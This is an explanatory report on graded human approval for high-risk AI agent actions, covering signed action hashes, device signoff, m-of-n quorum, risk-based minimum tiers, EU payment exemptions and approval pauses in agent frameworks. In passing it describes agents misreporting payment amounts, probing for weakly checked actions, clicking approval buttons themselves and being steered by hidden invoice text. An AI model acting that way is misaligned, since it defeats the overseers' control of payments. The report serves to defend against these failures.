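# Assurance tiers for human approval of high-risk actions: software approval, device signoff and m-of-n quorum

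## What an approval must prove, and the three tiers of evidence

Human approval is a control on actions that are costly, harmful or hard to reverse. Before a system releases a large payment, deletes data or changes someone's permissions, a person has to agree to that specific action. The initiator (the AI agent, program or person that proposes the action) must not also be the approver. Every approval leaves a record, and an assurance tier is a grade for how strong that record is as evidence that someone agreed. A database entry that an administrator could have typed in is weak evidence. Signatures from the personal devices of two named people are much harder to fake.

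Ordinary access control does not prove that a named person approved a specific action. When a company permits an agent to make payments, the permission holds from one payment to the next, so it does not show whether a named person agreed to the payment now waiting in the queue. In business email compromise, for example, a fraudster poses as a supplier or a manager and persuades staff to change the account that a payment goes to. As Schrock (2026) points out in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, the login and session are genuine, so checks on them find nothing wrong.

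Existing standards only partly close the gap. OAuth, the framework behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, has one extension that lets an application ask for precisely described rights and another that forces the user to log in again before a sensitive operation. According to Schrock, neither produces a named person's signature, covering the exact action, that another organisation could check later.

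Many systems need only ordinary logins, permissions and logs. Schrock (2026) accepts in *The EMILIA Protocol* that these are enough when a single organisation runs the agent, the payment system and the audit, and nobody outside will ever need convincing. There is a case for stronger evidence when somebody else bears the loss, or when an auditor, insurer or court may have to judge the matter months later and has reason to doubt the party that kept the log.

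### A wire of $2,400,000

The example used throughout is slightly adapted from Schrock's draft on authorization receipts. At 17:21:04 on 9 June 2026, an agent in a company's treasury department proposes to wire $2,400,000 to one beneficiary account. Company policy requires human approval for wires over $100,000. A second later, the system issues an approval request to the controller, Jordan Chen, which expires after 15 minutes, at 17:36:05. Chen approves at 17:24:40. The payment service that will release the money is the relying party, meaning the system or organisation that decides whether the evidence is good enough to act on. In Schrock's version, two people must approve the wire, each following the same steps as Chen.

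The record must tie Chen's approval to this wire and no other. If it holds only "Chen approved request 8841", anyone who can edit request 8841 after the approval can change the amount or the account, and Chen's approval will appear to cover the change.

A cryptographic hash solves part of this. A hash function computes a short fingerprint from data of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Anyone with the same data gets the same fingerprint, but changing one digit of the amount produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different inputs with the same fingerprint. The payment service can therefore recompute the fingerprint from the wire it is about to send and compare it with the one Chen approved.

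The comparison works only if both sides hash exactly the same characters, and there are many ways to write down the same wire. In JSON, a plain-text format for named values, one program may put the amount before the currency and another may put it after, or add a space. A person would read the two versions as identical, but their hashes have nothing in common. Canonical serialization removes the difference by fixing one way of writing the data. Schrock uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which puts the names in a set order, strips optional spaces and fixes the form of numbers. The action hash is then

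action hash = SHA-256(JCS(action))

where "action" is the full set of details: the type of operation, the system and resource it touches, the amount, the currency, the beneficiary account, the initiator, the governing policy and the time of the request. JCS settles layout only and has no notion of meaning. Schrock's example writes the amount as the text "2400000.00"; a program that wrote "2400000" would get a different hash for the same sum of money, and the check would fail. That is an inconvenience, but it errs in the safe direction.

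A hash shows that two sets of details match, but not who agreed to them, so the scheme also needs a digital signature. Chen keeps a private key for making signatures, and anyone may have the mathematically linked public key for checking them. A signature that passes this check shows that someone used Chen's private key to sign exactly that data.

The data Chen signs, which Schrock calls the authorization context, contains the action hash, Chen's identifier as approver, the exact version of the policy, the payment service the approval is meant for, the times of issue and expiry, and a random number that is never reused. The system serializes and hashes this bundle in the same way, and Chen's key signs the result. Each item blocks a particular misuse. Because the signature covers the expiry time, nobody can extend the 15 minutes to an hour. Because it also covers the payment service, an approval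 meant for one bank can't be used at another.

A signature alone does not prevent replay. Somebody could present Chen's valid approval twice within the 15 minutes and send the money twice. To prevent this, the payment service has to keep its own record of which approvals it has used and update that record in one indivisible step, so that two simultaneous attempts cannot both succeed.

Even a fresh, valid and unspent approval does not settle whether the wire should be sent. Schrock treats the approval as evidence and leaves the decision to the relying party, which may also check a sanctions list or apply a daily limit. Chen's signature does not show that the beneficiary is honest either. Schrock writes these drafts for the company EMILIA Protocol, which warns in its documentation, reproduced on Claude Code Marketplaces' *Mcp Server* page, that a valid approval does not establish that the bank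 details are legitimate.

### Five claims inside "a human approved"

Suppose the payment service now holds a signature that checks out. The natural summary is "Jordan Chen approved the wire", but that sentence runs together five claims, and the evidence for them is of very uneven quality:

1. A key enrolled under Chen's name signed the details of this wire.
2. A person was present and operating the key when it signed.
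3. That person was Jordan Chen.
4. The screen showed Chen this wire, with the true amount and the true account.
5. Chen understood what it meant and agreed to it freely.

Cryptography reliably settles the claim about the key. The other four claims depend on hardware, office procedure and psychology, in roughly that order.

An approval must prove, among other things, that a person was present. Any program that can read a key stored in an ordinary file can sign with it, and in a company that runs AI agents, one of those programs may be the agent requesting the money. Schrock makes the more general point that a current credential does not show that a human, rather than an agent, operated the key. A device that signs only after checking a fingerprint, face or PIN provides some evidence of presence.

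That check does not show whose finger it was. Schrock leaves proof of real-world identity outside the receipt format. A receipt proves only that a key enrolled under a certain identifier signed. The link between that identifier and the human being Jordan Chen comes from the company's directory of approvers, and it is only as reliable as the procedure by which the company enrolled the key. An attacker who controls the directory cannot forge a signature by Chen's key but can enrol their own key under Chen's name, which Schrock calls "relocating the forgery rather than preventing it". The receipts draft therefore requires the company that employs the approvers, not the vendor that runs the approval service, to control the key that signs the directory. If the vendor runs the directory on the company's behalf, a company administrator or a group of existing approvers must countersign each new entry.

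The fourth claim can fail while the first three hold. Malicious software on Chen's laptop could display a routine payment of $2,400 while passing the hash of the $2,400,000 wire to the key. Chen would be present and the right person, and the signature would be valid, but Chen would never have seen the wire it approved. Schrock requires the signing program to build its display from the same data that went into the hash, but concedes that verifying the receipt does not show that the program did so. An optional addition to the scheme gives some evidence about the displayed text, but does not show that the text reached the physical screen.

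No signature can prove the fifth claim. Chen may have tapped "approve" out of habit, misread the account, or been under threat from a caller. Schrock lists comprehension among the things a receipt does not establish and makes no claim about legal consent. This caution seems right. The danger is that someone reading the audit file will see a valid signature, which is evidence for the first claim, and assume the fifth is proven too.

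### Software, device signoff and quorum

Software approval is the lowest and most familiar tier. Chen logs in to a workflow tool and clicks a button, and the tool's server records that Chen approved the wire at 17:24:40. That record is the evidence, so it is only as reliable as the server operator's honesty and security. Schrock describes the usual arrangement as a click stored in a changeable database that the approval system's own operator controls. Adding cryptography does not always help. In some older systems, the operator logs the approver in and then signs on the approver's behalf. Schrock advises relying parties to treat that signature as the operator's assertion, not the approver's. Having a program keep the key for Chen on Chen's own computer is better because the operator no longer holds it, but other software on that computer may still be able to use it.

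Device signoff moves the private key into the approver's own phone, laptop or plug-in security key. The device uses the web standard WebAuthn to sign the hash of this one request, and only after a local fingerprint, face or PIN check. In the example, a prompt appears on Chen's phone, Chen looks at the amount and the account and touches the sensor, and the phone returns the signature. The company that runs the approval service never has the private key, so neither a dishonest employee there nor an intruder on its servers can produce Chen's signature. This tier gives good evidence that the enrolled key signed and fair evidence that somebody was there to unlock it.

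An m-of-n quorum requires at least m different people, out of n eligible ones, to approve the same action, and none of them may be its initiator. When m is 2, this is the two-person rule, which Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, traces to nuclear release, large treasury movements and changes to production credentials. If the $2,400,000 wire needs two approvals, Chen's signature alone cannot release it, however good that signature is. A quorum protects against the corruption, coercion or carelessness of one person and the theft of one device, which a better device would not prevent.

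The three tiers run from weakest to strongest only if the quorum is made up of device signoffs. The number of people who approve is separate from how strongly each approval is proved, and in plenty of offices two people click "approve" in the same software. Such a quorum is stronger than one click in some ways but weaker than one device signoff in others, since an intruder on the server can fake two clicks about as easily as one. Schrock's quorum draft orders the tiers by building the quorum from individual signoffs, with device signatures as the standard case, so that the top tier contains the middle one. A relying party then sets an assurance floor for each kind of action, which is the lowest tier it will accept.

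### Where the scheme comes from

The labels come from several documents by Schrock. *The Agent Action Control Manifest* (Schrock, 2026), a July 2026 draft, describes a file that a service publishes to list its consequential actions and the minimum "assurance_class" it will accept for each. The worked example is a tool for releasing payments, whose minimum is "class_a", the device tier. The software tier appears there only in the name of a test, "software_on_classA_refused", which a service passes by refusing software-level evidence for an action that requires the device tier. The quorum comes from the separate EP-QUORUM draft. For the taxonomy itself, Schrock refers readers to a companion draft, *Assurance Classes for Authorization Receipts*, also of July 2026.

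The vocabulary has not settled. The receipts draft of August 2026 defines key classes A (keys on the approver's device), B (keys in software) and C (keys in the operator's custody), and Schrock insists there that the letters describe who holds the key and are not universal grades of assurance. *Reliance Agreements* (Schrock, 2026), another August draft, permits the values S, H, V and Q for the minimum class and also warns that they create no universal taxonomy. Two systems that both require "class A" may therefore require different things. It is safer to ask whether a device checked its user, who holds the key, and how many different people signed.

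All these documents are Internet-Drafts, not standards. Internet-Drafts are working papers that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews or replaces it; the manifest's expiry date is 3 January 2027. The IETF's public database lists the quorum draft and Schrock's receipts draft as individual submissions, outside every stream that leads to publication as an RFC, the IETF's permanent document series. Schrock has marked the receipts draft as intended for the standards track, but this reflects the author's intention, not a decision by the IETF.

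The text is also still changing quickly. Schrock posted the first version of the receipts draft in June 2026 and had reached revision 12 by August. The September revision of the quorum draft withdraws a security property that earlier revisions had claimed, because the old construction did not provide it. Schrock deserves credit for admitting this openly, but a company that had built on the earlier text would have been relying on a guarantee it did not have.

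There are few signs of use. Schrock says the manifest's payment example is abridged from a live deployment but does not name the deployment. According to the company's documentation, an outside author wrote a version of the checking software that passes a fixed set of 164 test cases. The company's own three versions agree with one another, but Schrock calls that a same-team consistency check, not independent evidence. The package page for EMILIA Protocol's *@emilia-protocol/mcp-server*, which connects AI agents to the approval service, showed 78 downloads a week and one maintainer in about August 2026. Download counts don't reliably reflect private installations, and this is one package among several, but such a low figure suggests that the software is not widely used.

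## How the risk of an action sets the minimum tier

A payment service can't demand two signatures for everything, and it shouldn't accept a single click for a $2,400,000 wire. It needs a rule that fixes the assurance floor for each action before it asks anyone for approval. One way to write the rule is as a function. Facts about the action go in, and a minimum tier comes out:

floor = f(reversibility, amount, data exposed, reach, counterparty)

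Reach is the number of records, people or other systems the action affects. The counterparty is whoever receives the money or the data, and a new one is riskier than one the company has dealt with for years. The output is 0 for no human approval, 1 for software approval, 2 for device signoff, or 3 for a quorum whose members each use device signoff. Treating these as a single scale is a simplification, but it works well enough for writing policy.

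The amount of money an action moves would, alone, be a poor guide to its minimum tier. Deleting a customer database or giving an agent permission to make payments moves no money, but either could do more damage than a large wire transfer.

### Why the floor should never fall as risk rises

Suppose a company requires two signatures for payments between $10,000 and $50,000, but only a click for payments above $50,000, because senior treasury staff handle those. A fraudster with a false invoice for $40,000 can raise it to $60,000, which brings in more money and faces a weaker check. Anyone who can choose the details of an action can look for places where a riskier action gets a weaker check. An AI agent might find one by trial and error while trying to finish a task.

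The function should therefore be monotone, meaning that if one action is at least as risky as another on every fact, its minimum tier must be at least as high.

A policy with many rules can easily break this condition by accident. Take a list in which "payments to existing suppliers need software approval" comes before "payments over $100,000 need a quorum". If the system stops at the first rule that matches, a $2,400,000 wire to an existing supplier needs only a click. The remedy is to check every rule and let the strictest one win:

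floor = the highest tier required by any rule that matches the action

If each rule has the form "at or above this level of risk, require at least this tier", the required tier is monotone: it never falls as risk rises. A riskier action is still subject to every rule that applied at the lower risk, and the highest tier among the applicable rules is the minimum. Schrock adopts the same principle in the action control manifest, the file in which a service lists its consequential actions. Software that finds more than one matching entry must apply the most restrictive one.

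Averaging is a worse method. If a company scores each of the five facts from 1 to 10, an irreversible deletion that scores 10 for reversibility and 1 for everything else averages 2.8, which looks harmless.

### Taking the facts from the system of record

The function must take its facts from the system of record, meaning the database or ledger that the organisation treats as authoritative. If it relied on the agent's report instead, an agent that reported $900 for a $2,400,000 wire would get the floor for $900. In Schrock's payment example, the tool must take five details from the system of record: the type of action, the amount, the currency, the identifier of the payment instruction and a hash of the beneficiary account. These details tie the approval to one exact payment and also determine which floor applies.

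The agent's report can be wrong even if the agent isn't malicious. For example, the agent may have read an invoice containing hidden instructions. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns about this in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of its guidance for companies that build agents. AWS says a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request must not make the final decision on risk, because the content could cause it to mark the request as low-risk. AWS recommends that fixed rules make that decision. A language model may suggest a risk level, which the rules then check.

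The payment instruction gives the amount and the account, and reversibility can come from a fixed table with one entry for each kind of payment or database operation. The database can measure a deletion's reach by counting the rows the command would remove, which is better than trusting the agent's estimate. Deciding whether a counterparty is new takes more care. In business email compromise, the supplier is often an existing one and only the bank account has changed, so the test has to check the account number rather than the supplier's name.

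The minimum tier also depends on how the action is classified, and an attacker may find the classification easier to change than the amount. If refunds have a lower minimum tier than payments, a payment labelled as a refund can be approved at the lower tier. The service should determine the action's type from what the command will actually do.

Schrock's manifest separates descriptions of risk from requirements. Each entry has a "risk" label and may have an "effects" block that describes the likely consequences. In the payment example, the risk is "critical", and the effects are irreversible, expose regulated data, fall in the high cost class and spread to the ledger, the counterparty's bank and the settlement system. Both fields are advisory and help an agent's software or a human approver weigh the action before anyone seeks authorisation. A separate field, "assurance_class", sets the minimum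 tier, so changing "critical" to "low" does not change that minimum. Schrock adds that an action in a low cost class may still be irreversible and need the strongest tier.

The manifest does not distinguish payments by amount. Each entry matches an action by its protocol and tool, or by its web address, and names one minimum class, so a $50 payment and a $2,400,000 wire sent through the same tool get the same minimum. Schrock describes the manifest as static and leaves the actual amount to the moment of execution, so any thresholds by amount have to be set in the payment service's own policy.

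Schrock's later work has moved in the same direction. *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026) replaced the manifest draft in July, less than three weeks after that draft's date. Its August revision defines no manifest format and treats any published list of requirements as information for callers, which can't override the service's live settings. The agent may propose an action but may not choose or weaken the controls on it, and the service must derive or check the amount and destination itself. The revision keeps the distinction between a risk label and a requirement, but the manifest's field names may not be worth building on.

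### Payment exemptions in the EU

Regulators were tying the strength of a check to the risk of a payment long before anyone proposed doing so for agents. EU law generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, which means at least two of three kinds of proof: something the payer knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out when a bank or other payment provider may skip this authentication.

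Article 16 exempts online payments of up to €30 from strong authentication if the payer has spent no more than €100 in such payments, or made no more than five in a row, since the last strong authentication. Article 11 allows higher amounts for contactless payments in shops, up to €50 each and €150 in total, with the same alternative limit of five payments.

The cumulative limits stop a thief from draining an account €30 at a time. Read literally, however, the €100 test counts only previous payments, so a payer who has already spent exactly €100 may make one more payment of €30, for a total of €130. Under the five-payment test, a sixth payment is still exempt because only five came before it, and six payments of €30 total €180. A company writing its own limit can avoid this by including the pending payment in the total or count.

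Article 18 lets providers exempt larger online payments if their own fraud rates are low enough:

| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type, over a rolling 90 days. It includes payments that went through strong authentication. Besides having a low rate, the provider must analyse each payment in real time and find no warning signs, such as malware, unusual spending or an abnormal location.

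At a fraud rate of 0.13%, the expected fraud loss on a €100 card payment is 13 cents. It is 15 cents on a €250 payment at a rate of 0.06%, and 5 cents on a €500 payment at 0.01%. In effect, the Commission accepts an expected loss of up to about 15 cents on an exempt card payment in return for a quicker checkout.

A provider can also lose the exemption. It must report to its regulator as soon as its fraud rate exceeds the limit, and must stop using the exemption in that band after two consecutive quarters above it. It can qualify again after one quarter at or below the limit. Auditors check the figures at least once a year.

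The European scheme differs from a strictest-rule policy in that strong authentication is the default and any single exemption can remove it. Under Article 13, for instance, a payer can use strong authentication to put a payee on a trusted list, and the provider may then skip it for later payments to that payee. The article sets no maximum amount. Article 17 allows an exemption for companies that use dedicated corporate payment systems, if the authorities are satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. A wire like Jordan Chen's might well fall under this exemption. Such exemptions are reasonable for a bank with its own fraud monitoring, but a company copying the idea for AI agents would do better to cap the amount.

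The EU is replacing the law behind these rules with a Payment Services Regulation (PSR). The Council of the EU's final compromise text of April 2026 keeps the old grounds for exemptions (fraud risk, amount, recurrence and payment channel) and adds whether the payer is a consumer. The articles on authentication leave any new euro thresholds to the European Banking Authority, which must send draft standards to the Commission within a year of the PSR's entry into force. The text also makes explicit that no exemption is mandatory, so a provider may always require strong authentication when the circumstances look suspicious. Payers must also use strong authentication to raise a spending limit remotely, even though this moves no money.

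None of this was law by early November. The payments writer Berryman (2026) explained in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none and that Parliament still had to vote. Most of the PSR will apply only 21 months after the new laws enter into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. The 2018 figures will therefore probably stay in use until at least late 2028.

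### Impact levels and a statutory two-person check

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a coarser method in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025). An organisation considers what harm would follow if the wrong person got into an online service. The harms include financial loss, exposure of information and danger to life. The organisation rates the impact as low, moderate or high, which gives a starting assurance level of 1, 2 or 3. It may then adjust the level for reasons such as privacy, usability or particular threats, but must document why.

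NIST's method grades a whole service and its user groups, not each transaction, so an organisation can't use it alone to distinguish a $50 payment from a $2,400,000 one. Its advantage is that the starting level depends on how bad a failure would be, so the organisation doesn't have to estimate how likely one is. This suits actions such as deletions and permission changes, for which few companies have a useful record of past failures.

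Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets the minimum tier by the kind of action. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies a person from a distance, for example by matching a face on camera against a database. Nobody using such a system may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In this report's terms, this is a quorum with m = 2, though the article doesn't require either person to sign with a device.

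The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers two-person verification disproportionate, although these are among the fields where a false match could do the most harm. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this class of system, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### Proposals for AI agents

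AWS applies the same reasoning to agents, but its guidance is inconsistent about where human approval should begin. Under its security guidance, agents may read data freely, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, deletions and external communications need stricter approval, such as several reviewers or one reviewer reached through a separate channel. Under its reliability guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, low-risk, reversible actions proceed without human involvement, medium-risk actions proceed with a notification to an operator, and only high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. An agent correcting a typing error in a customer record would therefore need a reviewer under the security guidance but not under the reliability guidance.

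Unlike approval, notification doesn't let anyone stop an action before it happens. An operator who learns about a wire transfer after it has gone out can only try to recover the money. Notification makes sense for reversible actions, provided somebody reads the message in time to reverse the action.

*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a general interface for matching assurance to risk. Like Schrock's documents, it is an individual Internet-Draft with no standing as a standard. Before an action, the system uses a "risk signal" to choose the required assurance from an ordered set of levels, and it allows the action only if the evidence meets that requirement. For agents that carry out tasks, the levels run from acting alone, through drafting something for a person to confirm, to waiting for a person's authorisation. The system also records the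 risk signal, the method that produced it, the level required and whether the evidence met it, so an auditor can see why an action needed only a click.

Zagarella does not explain how to calculate the risk, which is the hardest part, but the draft suggests how the minimum tier could change with an agent's track record. When a check on the agent's work fails, the requirement for that class of action immediately goes up one level. It comes down only after the agent has kept a high pass rate over several rounds of evaluation. Zagarella reasons that a missed safety problem is usually worse than some extra checking. By contrast, under the EU payment rules, a provider loses the exemption only after missing its target for two quarters and can regain it after one good quarter.

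For irreversible actions, Zagarella's approach seems the better default, but reacting to every failure could be a problem at high volume. An agent that performs 1,000 checked actions a day and passes 99.9% of the checks will fail about once a day. If the floor takes a week of good results to come down, it will reach its maximum within days and stay there. The draft is also unclear about whether one failure is enough to raise the requirement. One passage requires an increase after any failure, while another makes no change as long as the pass rate stays between two thresholds, so the two could conflict after one failure in 1,000.

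An attacker can also manufacture a track record. An agent could complete hundreds of trivial tasks correctly and then propose a large payment. Zagarella warns about false passes in the record, and about attackers who lower the requirement by influencing the risk signal. One protection is to let a bad record raise the minimum tier but never let a good record lower it below what the amount and the other facts require.

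### A worked policy for payments

The table below shows an example policy for payments by AI agents. The payment service checks every row and applies the highest tier among the rows that match. The policy is stricter than the one in the wire example, which requires human approval only above $100,000.

| What the payment service's own records show | Minimum tier |
|---|---|
| Any payment | No human approval |
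| Running total over $1,000 | Software approval |
| Running total over $10,000 | Device signoff |
| Running total over $100,000 | Quorum of two device signoffs |
| Beneficiary account is new, or changed in the last 30 days | Device signoff |
| Change to these limits or to the list of approvers | Quorum of two device signoffs |

The running total makes many small payments count as one large one. To decide whether a payment needs a given tier, the service adds its amount to all payments that left the same company account in the previous seven days with weaker approval than that tier requires. For the quorum test, these are the payments that went out with one device signoff, a click or no approval. Payments that a quorum has already approved don't count, since two people have looked at them.

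An agent can pay a familiar supplier $800 in a quiet week without human approval. If it pays another familiar supplier $300 the next day, the second payment needs software approval because it would bring the total of unapproved payments to $1,100. An $800 payment to a new account needs a device signoff even if it is the first payment that week. Jordan Chen's $2,400,000 wire needs a quorum whatever else happened that week.

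Suppose someone splits that wire into 25 payments of $96,000. If the limits applied only to single payments, one approver could release them all, because each is under $100,000. With the running total, the first payment needs one device signoff, but the second would bring the total to $192,000 and therefore needs two people. In any seven days, at most $100,000 can leave the account without a quorum, at most $10,000 without at least a device signoff, and at most $1,000 without human approval.

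This guarantee depends on the service tracking the total by company account rather than by agent, because anyone who can start one agent can usually start ten. The service must also update the totals in the same indivisible step that releases a payment, as it does with its record of used approvals.

A thief could still take $100,000 every week with one approver's signature, or $5,200,000 in a year. A second limit over a longer period, perhaps $500,000 in 90 days, would reduce that total. The last row of the table covers changes to the limit itself, because raising it from $100,000 to $10,000,000 moves no money but removes the quorum requirement from almost every later payment.

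### When a second approver is worth the cost

The thresholds in the table are round numbers, but a simple calculation can test them. Suppose a second approver costs $15 in staff time. With one approver, 1 payment in 10,000 goes out wrongly, through fraud or error. With two, the figure is 1 in 100,000. The second approver then prevents 9 wrongful releases in every 100,000 payments, a reduction of 0.00009. The check pays for itself when the expected saving is greater than the cost:

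0.00009 × loss > $15, so loss > $15 ÷ 0.00009 ≈ $167,000

For the $2,400,000 wire, the second approver saves an average of $216 for $15 of work. For a $100,000 payment, the average saving is $9, which is less than the $15, so on these figures the quorum threshold in the table is somewhat too low. A company might keep it anyway if losing $100,000would seriously hurt it, because the calculation uses only averages and gives a small chance of ruin the same weight as frequent small losses.

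The loss in the formula is the amount the company expects not to recover. If it usually recovers half of a misdirected payment, the break-even amount doubles to about $333,000. The break-even amount also depends heavily on how often payments go wrong and how many of the first approver's mistakes the second approver catches. To cut the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the second approver must catch 90% of those mistakes.

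| Wrongful releases with one approver | Share the second approver stops | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | $17,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | $167,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | $1,500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | $1,667,000 |

A second approver who approves because the first one did may catch very little, which moves the break-even point into the millions. The calculation also assumes the same error rate for payments of every size, but thieves may target large payments or payments just under a known threshold.

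### Guessed risks, slow work and ways around the floor

For most companies, the risk figures are guesses. A business that makes 2,000 large payments a year, with a true wrongful-release rate of 1 in 10,000, would see one wrongful release about every five years. It couldn't tell from its own records whether the rate was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50,000. The EU can base exemptions on fraud rates because payment providers handle enormous numbers of transactions and auditors check the results.

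The objection is weaker against the function itself, because the amount, the account number and the date of the last change are facts, and only the thresholds involve judgement. Small mistakes in a threshold also cost little. On the figures above, requiring a second approver at $100,000 instead of $167,000 wastes at most $6 per payment. The serious danger is a threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten or more. If a company has no data, it seems more sensible to follow NIST and set the floor by how bad the outcome would be, starting from the largest loss the company is prepared to let one person cause.

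A high minimum tier also slows work down. If an approver spends two minutes on each of 400 daily payments, approvals take more than 13 hours of staff time a day. AWS warns that sending every action to a human reviewer leads to rubber-stamp approvals. Such approvals still delay the work but provide little checking. Approving routine payments in batches saves time, as long as the approver sees the total and the payees.

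Standing approvals also save time. A person approves a pattern once, such as the monthly rent, and later payments that fit it go through. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations if each one covers a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and the company can audit and revoke it. It advises against approving all future operations of a given type. For payments, a natural rule is to base the tier on the total amount a standing approval could release. Rent of $8,000 a month for a year totals $96,000, which a single device signoff could authorize under the table above. At $9,000 a month, the total is $108,000, and two people would have to approve it.

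People who find the approved route too slow may look for another, such as the bank's own website, an administrator's password or an emergency procedure that nobody switched off. A strict floor on the agent's payment tool then gives little protection. In the draft on the action evidence boundary, Schrock requires a company to document every path that bypasses the check, including emergency and administrator access, and doesn't allow it to claim complete control while important ones remain open. Companies will always need some emergency route, and giving it its own floor and a low spending limit is safer than leaving it out of the policy.

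## Approval in software

Software approval is any approval that a program could record or sign without the approver's own device first checking a fingerprint, face or PIN. In the example policy, it is the minimum once the running total passes $1,000. It comes in several forms, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest, with Jordan Chen as the approver:

| Form | What the record is | Who could produce it without Chen | What an outsider could check later |
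|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" typed in the agent's chat | A line in the conversation log | The agent's software, its operator, anyone at Chen's keyboard | Only the operator's copy of the log |
| Button in a workflow tool | A database row with an account name, a request number and a time | A database administrator, anyone using Chen's login | Only the operator's copy of the database |
| Push notification or one-time code | The login provider's log, sometimes with a signed token | The provider, or a caller who talks Chen into helping | The provider's signature, if there is one |
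| Signature by a key the service keeps | A signed approval | The service, or an intruder on its servers | That the service's key signed these details |
| Signature by a software key Chen holds | A signed approval | Other software on Chen's computer, or a thief with a copy of the key | That Chen's enrolled key signed these details |

The order is approximate. A push approval run by an independent bank can be better evidence of Chen's consent than a signature from the approval service's own key, because the bank has less reason to fake that consent.

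### A typed "yes" and a button

In the simplest arrangement, the agent writes "I'm about to wire $2,400,000 to this account. Go ahead?" and Chen types "yes". The weak point is whatever interprets the reply. If the language model does it, the model may treat "yes, once you've checked the account" as unconditional approval. It may also accept text hidden in an invoice, such as "the controller has already agreed", as approval.

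An ordinary program outside the model should therefore read the answer. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, includes a sample that does this. The sample prints the name and details of the proposed action, prompts with "[y/N]", and treats anything except "y" or "yes" as a refusal. It still doesn't verify who typed the answer.

An approval button in a workflow tool requires a login, so the record shows which account approved the action. But an agent that controls a browser where the approver is logged in can also click the button, and the database row will look the same as if the approver had clicked it.

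Some operators protect their logs with message authentication codes, which are checksums computed with a secret key. If each entry's code also covers the entry before it, an intruder without the key can't alter the history without detection. Schrock points out that only someone who holds the same key can check such a log. An auditor who receives the key could therefore also compute valid codes for a false history, as the operator already can.

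### How agent frameworks pause for approval

Agent frameworks handle pausing and resuming well. They mostly leave it to the developer to establish who approved.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the developer marks a tool as needing approval always or only when a function returns true. When the model calls the tool, the run stops and returns the names of the agent and the tool, along with the details of the call. The application approves or rejects the call, then resumes the run. If the decision will take a while, the application can save the paused run as text in a database.

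Each decision normally covers one tool call, identified by its call ID. If the application sets "always_approve", later calls to that tool run without further approval. Someone who approves a $50 payment this way may also be approving a later $2,400,000 payment. AWS advises against this kind of blanket permission.

The approver need not be human. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a pause in which "a person or policy" can decide, and its sample code prints "Approval required" and then approves the call without asking anyone. This keeps the sample short, but nothing in the approval step it demonstrates would distinguish this automatic approval from a person's. A company that wants to know which person approved an action has to record that itself.

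LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, has an interrupt() function that saves the agent's state and waits. Another program later resumes the run with a value such as true or false. Developers can require the answer to have certain fields, but this doesn't check who sent it, so any program with access to resume the run can supply "true".

When LangGraph resumes after a pause for approval, it restarts the whole step that contained the pause, so any code before the pause runs again. If a developer puts a wire transfer there, the transfer goes out once before anyone approves it and again when the step restarts. LangChain tells developers to put such actions after the pause and to look up prices and policies again, since they may have changed during the pause.

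LangChain also lets the reviewer edit an action before it runs. If Chen corrects the account number, the approval record has to contain the corrected wire, because the original action hash no longer matches.

Frameworks differ on what happens when nobody answers an approval request. LangGraph waits indefinitely, so the application would have to enforce the 15-minute limit on Chen's approval. Cloudflare's sample expense workflow waits up to seven days and takes the approver's name from "approvedBy", an ordinary text field. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a preview of a policy system for agents, requires the application to block an action that needs approval if no approval system is available, which is the right default for payments.

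LangChain advises companies that keep approvals in a separate system to have the agent treat the resume value only as a sign that the operator has come back, and look up the decision in the approval system. An attacker who forges a resume value of "true" then only causes the agent to check again. The same design works with stronger assurance tiers, since the framework only has to pause while another system collects the evidence.

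### Approval through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications (clients) to outside tools, which run on servers. A server sometimes needs an answer from the user in the middle of a task. In the July 2026 version, the server replies that it needs input, and the client asks the user and repeats the original call with the answer attached (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The database company Supabase plans to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data.

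The user can accept, decline or cancel a request. The Model Context Protocol specification *Elicitation* (2026) reserves "cancel" for cases such as closing the window, so a dismissed request can be recorded separately from a refusal.

The answer reaches the server through the client, so a faulty or malicious client can return "accept" without showing anyone the question. The developer guide "Model Context Protocol's *input_required*" therefore says servers should treat the answers as untrusted.

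A server can also give the client a block of saved state to return with the answer. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires the server to treat this block as possibly altered by an attacker, and to protect it against tampering if it affects authorization. The server should also tie the block to the logged-in user, a short expiry and a digest of the original request. A client could submit the same block twice before it expires, so a payment server still needs its record of used approvals.

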